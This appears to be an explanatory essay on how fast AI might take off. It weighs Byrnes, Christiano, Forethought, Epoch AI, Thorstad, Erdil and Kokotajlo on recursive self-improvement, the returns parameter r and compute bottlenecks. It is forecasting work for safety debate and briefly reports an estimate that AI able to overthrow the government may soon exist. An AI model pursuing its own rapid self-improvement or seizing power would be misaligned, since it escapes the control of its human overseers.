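Byrnes's hardware estimate is hard to believe without more evidence. One reader pointed out that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing them at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, or about 3,000 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. The estimate can be right only if the algorithm needs far fewer numbers than the brain has connections. That is possible, but nobody knows how the cortex works, and existing simulations of it are crude.

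Another objection is that somebody would have found such a profitable invention by now. Byrnes admitted that such breakthroughs are rare, but gave wheels on suitcases as an example of a simple idea that came late. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem then unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled it. The proof supports his point that an answer can exist even when great efforts have failed to find it, but it counts against his prediction that language models would never be more than ordinary research tools, like a search engine.

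The fourth step is also weaker than it looks. Byrnes allowed that an early version might earn money in robotics. A robot that could learn a new job in a few hours would be valuable even if it couldn't hold a conversation, and companies would compete to improve it. So there might be a period when weaker versions are useful after all, though it could be short.

### Whether OpenCog could jump in the same way

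Most of this argument doesn't apply to OpenCog. The brain is evidence that brain-like learning can produce a mind, but not that PLN, MOSES and a shared graph of knowledge can. Byrnes also expects one uniform method that keeps improving with size, while OpenCog's searches grow so fast that extra hardware may help very little.

Goertzel expected something similar to the fourth step. He thought OpenCog's methods would produce general intelligence only when nearly all of them worked together, so an almost finished system might look weak. But his reason was cognitive synergy, which has much less evidence behind it than the brain does.

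A symbolic design might share only one advantage, efficient use of hardware. If a program needs very little computing power, its owner can run huge numbers of copies as soon as it works. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report a small test of what such programs can do. Their 2026 program, AlexNot, has no neural network. They tried it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each show two to six pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and most people can solve most of the puzzles.

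AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. Like MOSES, it evolves candidate programs. Pattern-matchers built on ideas nearly all people share, such as movement and counting, suggest which changes to try.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 on each. Case and Danger say this score is on par with those of the top three entries from 2025, at less than a 5,000th of the cost, although those entries faced a different, private set of puzzles. Combined with the best neural entry from 2025, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, and they report that the combination beat either program alone.

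So a symbolic program can do some new reasoning very cheaply, and it can add to what a neural network does. This gives some support to integrative designs, though Case and Danger don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI. It doesn't show that symbolic AI has a lot of unused capacity, because that depends on how much better AlexNot would do with more computing power. Using 1,000 times as much would still cost only 3.5 cents a puzzle, but it might add only a few steps to the search, as with PLN. Solving grid puzzles is also a long way from designing AI, and AlexNot doesn't improve itself.

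### Christiano's case for a weaker version first

In 2018, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit AI safety group, made the best-known argument against sudden jumps. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse at it. The worse one will still be valuable, so people will use it and it will speed up research. When the better one arrives, the field will already be moving fast, so its owner will get only a small lead.

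Christiano didn't think the gap between chimpanzees and humans was a good counterexample. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies constantly select AI systems for usefulness. To make his view testable, he predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy normally grows by around 3%.

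The same reasoning applies to the advantages in Byrnes's fifth step. Developers can use speed, copying and size to make up for a weak design before AI reaches human level. Byrnes replied that a gradual takeoff would then require some other obstacle that kept an already impressive system from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he couldn't think of one. The cost of large training runs and experiments is an obvious candidate for language models. A system that trained on one graphics card wouldn't face that obstacle, so his reply is much stronger for his own design than for language models.

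Language models have so far followed Christiano's pattern. Their results on TasteVal rose from far below expert level in 2023 to above it in 2026, and in the meantime companies used the weaker models to write code. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that AI was already "dramatically speeding up" progress at the leading companies.

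The economic part of the forecast may still fail. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that, unless people slow down, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. World output would not have time to double before then. The takeoff could be hard even if each AI were only slightly better than the last, because they could arrive in such quick succession. Byrnes expects the jump to come from a different design, so steady progress in language models can't prove him wrong.

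### Three feedback loops

Byrnes and Christiano disagree about how much work each further improvement will take. Forethought tried to put numbers on this for three feedback loops, assuming that AI has taken over all the work in each:

| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress speeds up | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months to train a new model | about 50% | 10^12 |
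| Chip technology | Research on chips and how to make them | Many months to update factories and make new chips | about 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | about 80% | 10^5 with energy collected on Earth |

The chance rises to about 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict.

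Chip production is the most likely to speed up, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, but it is also the slowest. Only the software loop seems quick enough for a hard takeoff, and Forethought gave it no better than even odds. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software rapidly improves by a factor of 1,000, then improves more slowly until chips catch up.

Forethought estimated how much software could improve by comparing AI training with human learning. It assumed that the first AI to match top human experts would need 10^29 operations of training, while a person learns with about 10^24. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a 100,000-fold gain, and Forethought guessed that software could become another ten million times more efficient after that. Byrnes in effect expects a single invention to provide the first 100,000-fold gain. Automated researchers improving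 language models step by step would need about 17 doublings of efficiency to achieve the same gain.

How far AI could improve on the brain is especially uncertain. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses an estimate based on Chinchilla scaling, a rule for balancing a neural network's size against its training data. By this rule, an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts the estimate.

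### What the estimates of r imply

The software loop speeds up if the returns parameter r is above 1. To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software improved with how fast cumulative research effort grew. If a type of software doubled in efficiency three times while cumulative effort doubled twice, r was 1.5.

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research group Epoch AI, introduces new methods for such estimates. Epoch AI got values between 0.8 and 3.5 for different kinds of software. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought then adjusted for other kinds of progress, among other things, and got a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

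At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(1/1.2 − 1) = 0.89 times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means for ten doublings, a 1,000-fold gain, and for forty, which would use up nearly all of Forethought's 10^12:

| r | Ten doublings, if the first takes 12 months | Longest first doubling for ten in a year | Longest first doubling for forty in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 18,000 years | about half an hour | far less than a second |
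| 1.2 | about 6.3 years | 1.9 months | 1.3 months |
| 3.6 | about 2.5 years | 4.8 months | 4.7 months |

Under the central estimate, a hard takeoff therefore happens only if automation speeds up research a lot at the very beginning. Suppose software efficiency was improving three- to fourfold a year beforehand, doubling every six to seven and a half months. Research would then initially have to become three or four times as fast for ten doublings to fit into a year, and about five times as fast for forty. Such a large speedup is possible if AI can do nine-tenths of the work, since progress could then be up to ten times as fast.

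The last of the ten doublings would take about three weeks, much less than the three months it takes to train a new model.

The past data used to estimate r have a serious flaw. Chips and researchers increased together, so their effects are hard to separate. Suppose a company's software becomes 3.5 times as efficient in a year when its researchers do 1.6 times as much work and its chips for experiments quadruple. If the researchers' extra work caused all of the gain, r is about 2.7. If it caused less than about three-eighths of the gain, r is below 1 and the loop slows down.

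*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists further problems. Existing estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model but not how efficiently the model runs, and the returns on the two may differ. Economists have also tested their growth models on growth of a few percent a year, so the models may not work at the speed of an intelligence explosion.

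### Whether a fixed stock of chips would slow everything down

A million AI researchers might get little done if they had to share the same chips for their experiments. How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula, with equal weight on both inputs, is:

research output = (½ × chips^ρ + ½ × thinking^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

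Suppose that AI multiplies the amount of thinking by 1,000 and the number of chips stays the same:

| σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | no increase |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 1 | about 32 times as much |
| 2 | about 270 times as much |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise output only up to a ceiling. With σ at 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double output, so they couldn't keep progress speeding up.

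Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how four leading AI companies adjusted their use of computing power and researchers as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. In their main model, computing power and researchers could easily replace each other. But when they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, σ fell to about 0. Whether the data are consistent with an explosion therefore depends on whether researchers need to run experiments at full scale.

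The benefits of a new architecture may often appear only in large models. The transformer greatly improves large models but does much less for small ones, so a researcher with a small budget could easily have dismissed it. Forethought gives mixture of experts, in which only part of a network processes each piece of text, as another example.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives an estimate that counts against a takeoff. It puts the growth rate of computing power at 1.3, research labour at 0.85 and software at 1.1, and gives computing power two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third. The combined input then grows at about 1.15, and dividing software's growth rate by this gives an r of about 0.96. If the chips are fixed, only labour can grow, and the effective r falls to about 0.3. Each doubling would then take more than four times as long as the last, and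 progress would soon fade.

But AI researchers might find ways to need less computing power. They could get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, choose their experiments more carefully, or work on ideas that need no experiments. Better software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. TasteVal shows that models are already improving at choosing experiments, though only on small tasks.

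AI companies could settle much of this with data they already have or could collect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which calls Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive, suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. Since that is expensive, companies could use AI labour in the trials instead of people. Or they could ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

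A new architecture might take off faster if experiments on it need less computing power. For language models, the most important experiments can require thousands of chips. If Byrnes's design could train on one graphics card, a company with 100,000 chips could test 100,000 versions at once, and computing power would hardly limit its research. Hyperon's developers can also test some new parts without retraining a language model. But running more tests helps only if researchers have good ideas to test, and if what works at small scale also works at larger scale.

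### Thorstad's objections to fast growth

The philosopher David Thorstad, then at the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are implausible even if AI reaches human level. He disputed the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are as far above people as people are above mice. He argued that this claim needs very strong evidence and that its supporters had shown little more than that it was possible.

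A hard takeoff requires strong assumptions about growth. Thorstad calculated that intelligence would take 20 years to grow 1,000-fold even if it doubled every two years. In a model of Bostrom's, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows 1,000-fold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, but even that is too slow for a hard takeoff.

Thorstad's main reason for doubt was that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved at about the same rate from 1971 to 2014, but research became 18 times less productive. AI researchers would face the same problem, since easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

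This is true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because r already allows for ideas getting harder to find. In Thorstad's own example, if chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled about 21 times over the period. Research effort had to grow 18-fold to keep that up, or about four doublings. That makes r roughly 5, in line with Forethought's estimate from historical data. If better chips had automatically provided more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated despite the huge fall in productivity, but people had to design the chips. AI software differs because an improvement can directly increase the amount of research that the same computers do.

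Thorstad also made the familiar point that the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit the speed of the whole. Such a bottleneck would eventually stop progress from accelerating, but if research first ran ten times as fast for a year, it would still produce a decade's worth of progress, which could be very disruptive.

His best warning may be against extrapolating from past trends. A well-known 1960 model did this and predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed. Similarly, r may not stay above 1 as software approaches its limits. The growth model treats r as constant, so it probably overestimates how long an explosion would last.

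Evidence since 2022 has weakened Thorstad's case that fast growth is very unlikely. Forethought reported in March 2025 that effective training compute, which combines chips and software, had recently been doubling about every three months. Even without accelerating, growth at that rate would produce a 1,000-fold gain in two and a half years. But part of the growth came from buying more chips, and effective compute isn't the same as intelligence.

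### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

By late 2026, even Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher and prominent sceptic, thought a fast takeoff was a serious possibility. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel, the host, said Erdil saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produced AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's own estimate was 10–20% over the next three years.

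Erdil traced the disagreement to the software loop. An explosion would require AI researchers with fixed chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data to keep improving software by many factors of ten, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. He didn't think the evidence justified much confidence in that. His position is reasonable because estimates of r and σ differ so much, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to defend a probability close to zero.

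Kokotajlo thought companies were slightly more likely than not to automate AI research completely in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. That is still much sooner than the three decades to AGI given in a heading of Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Erdil also made forecasts for 2027 that are easier to check than a date for superintelligence. He predicted AI that could beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

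Kokotajlo also expected automated research to remove the current models' weaknesses fairly quickly, including their need for far more data than people need. The result would be AI that learns flexibly from all kinds of experience, which is much of what Byrnes expects from a brain-like design. So the two kinds of takeoff could be stages of a single takeoff, in which language models invent the architecture that replaces them. Byrnes thought in 2025 that people, not language models, would probably discover the new architecture. But he wasn't sure it mattered to him who did, because he was worried about what would come afterwards.
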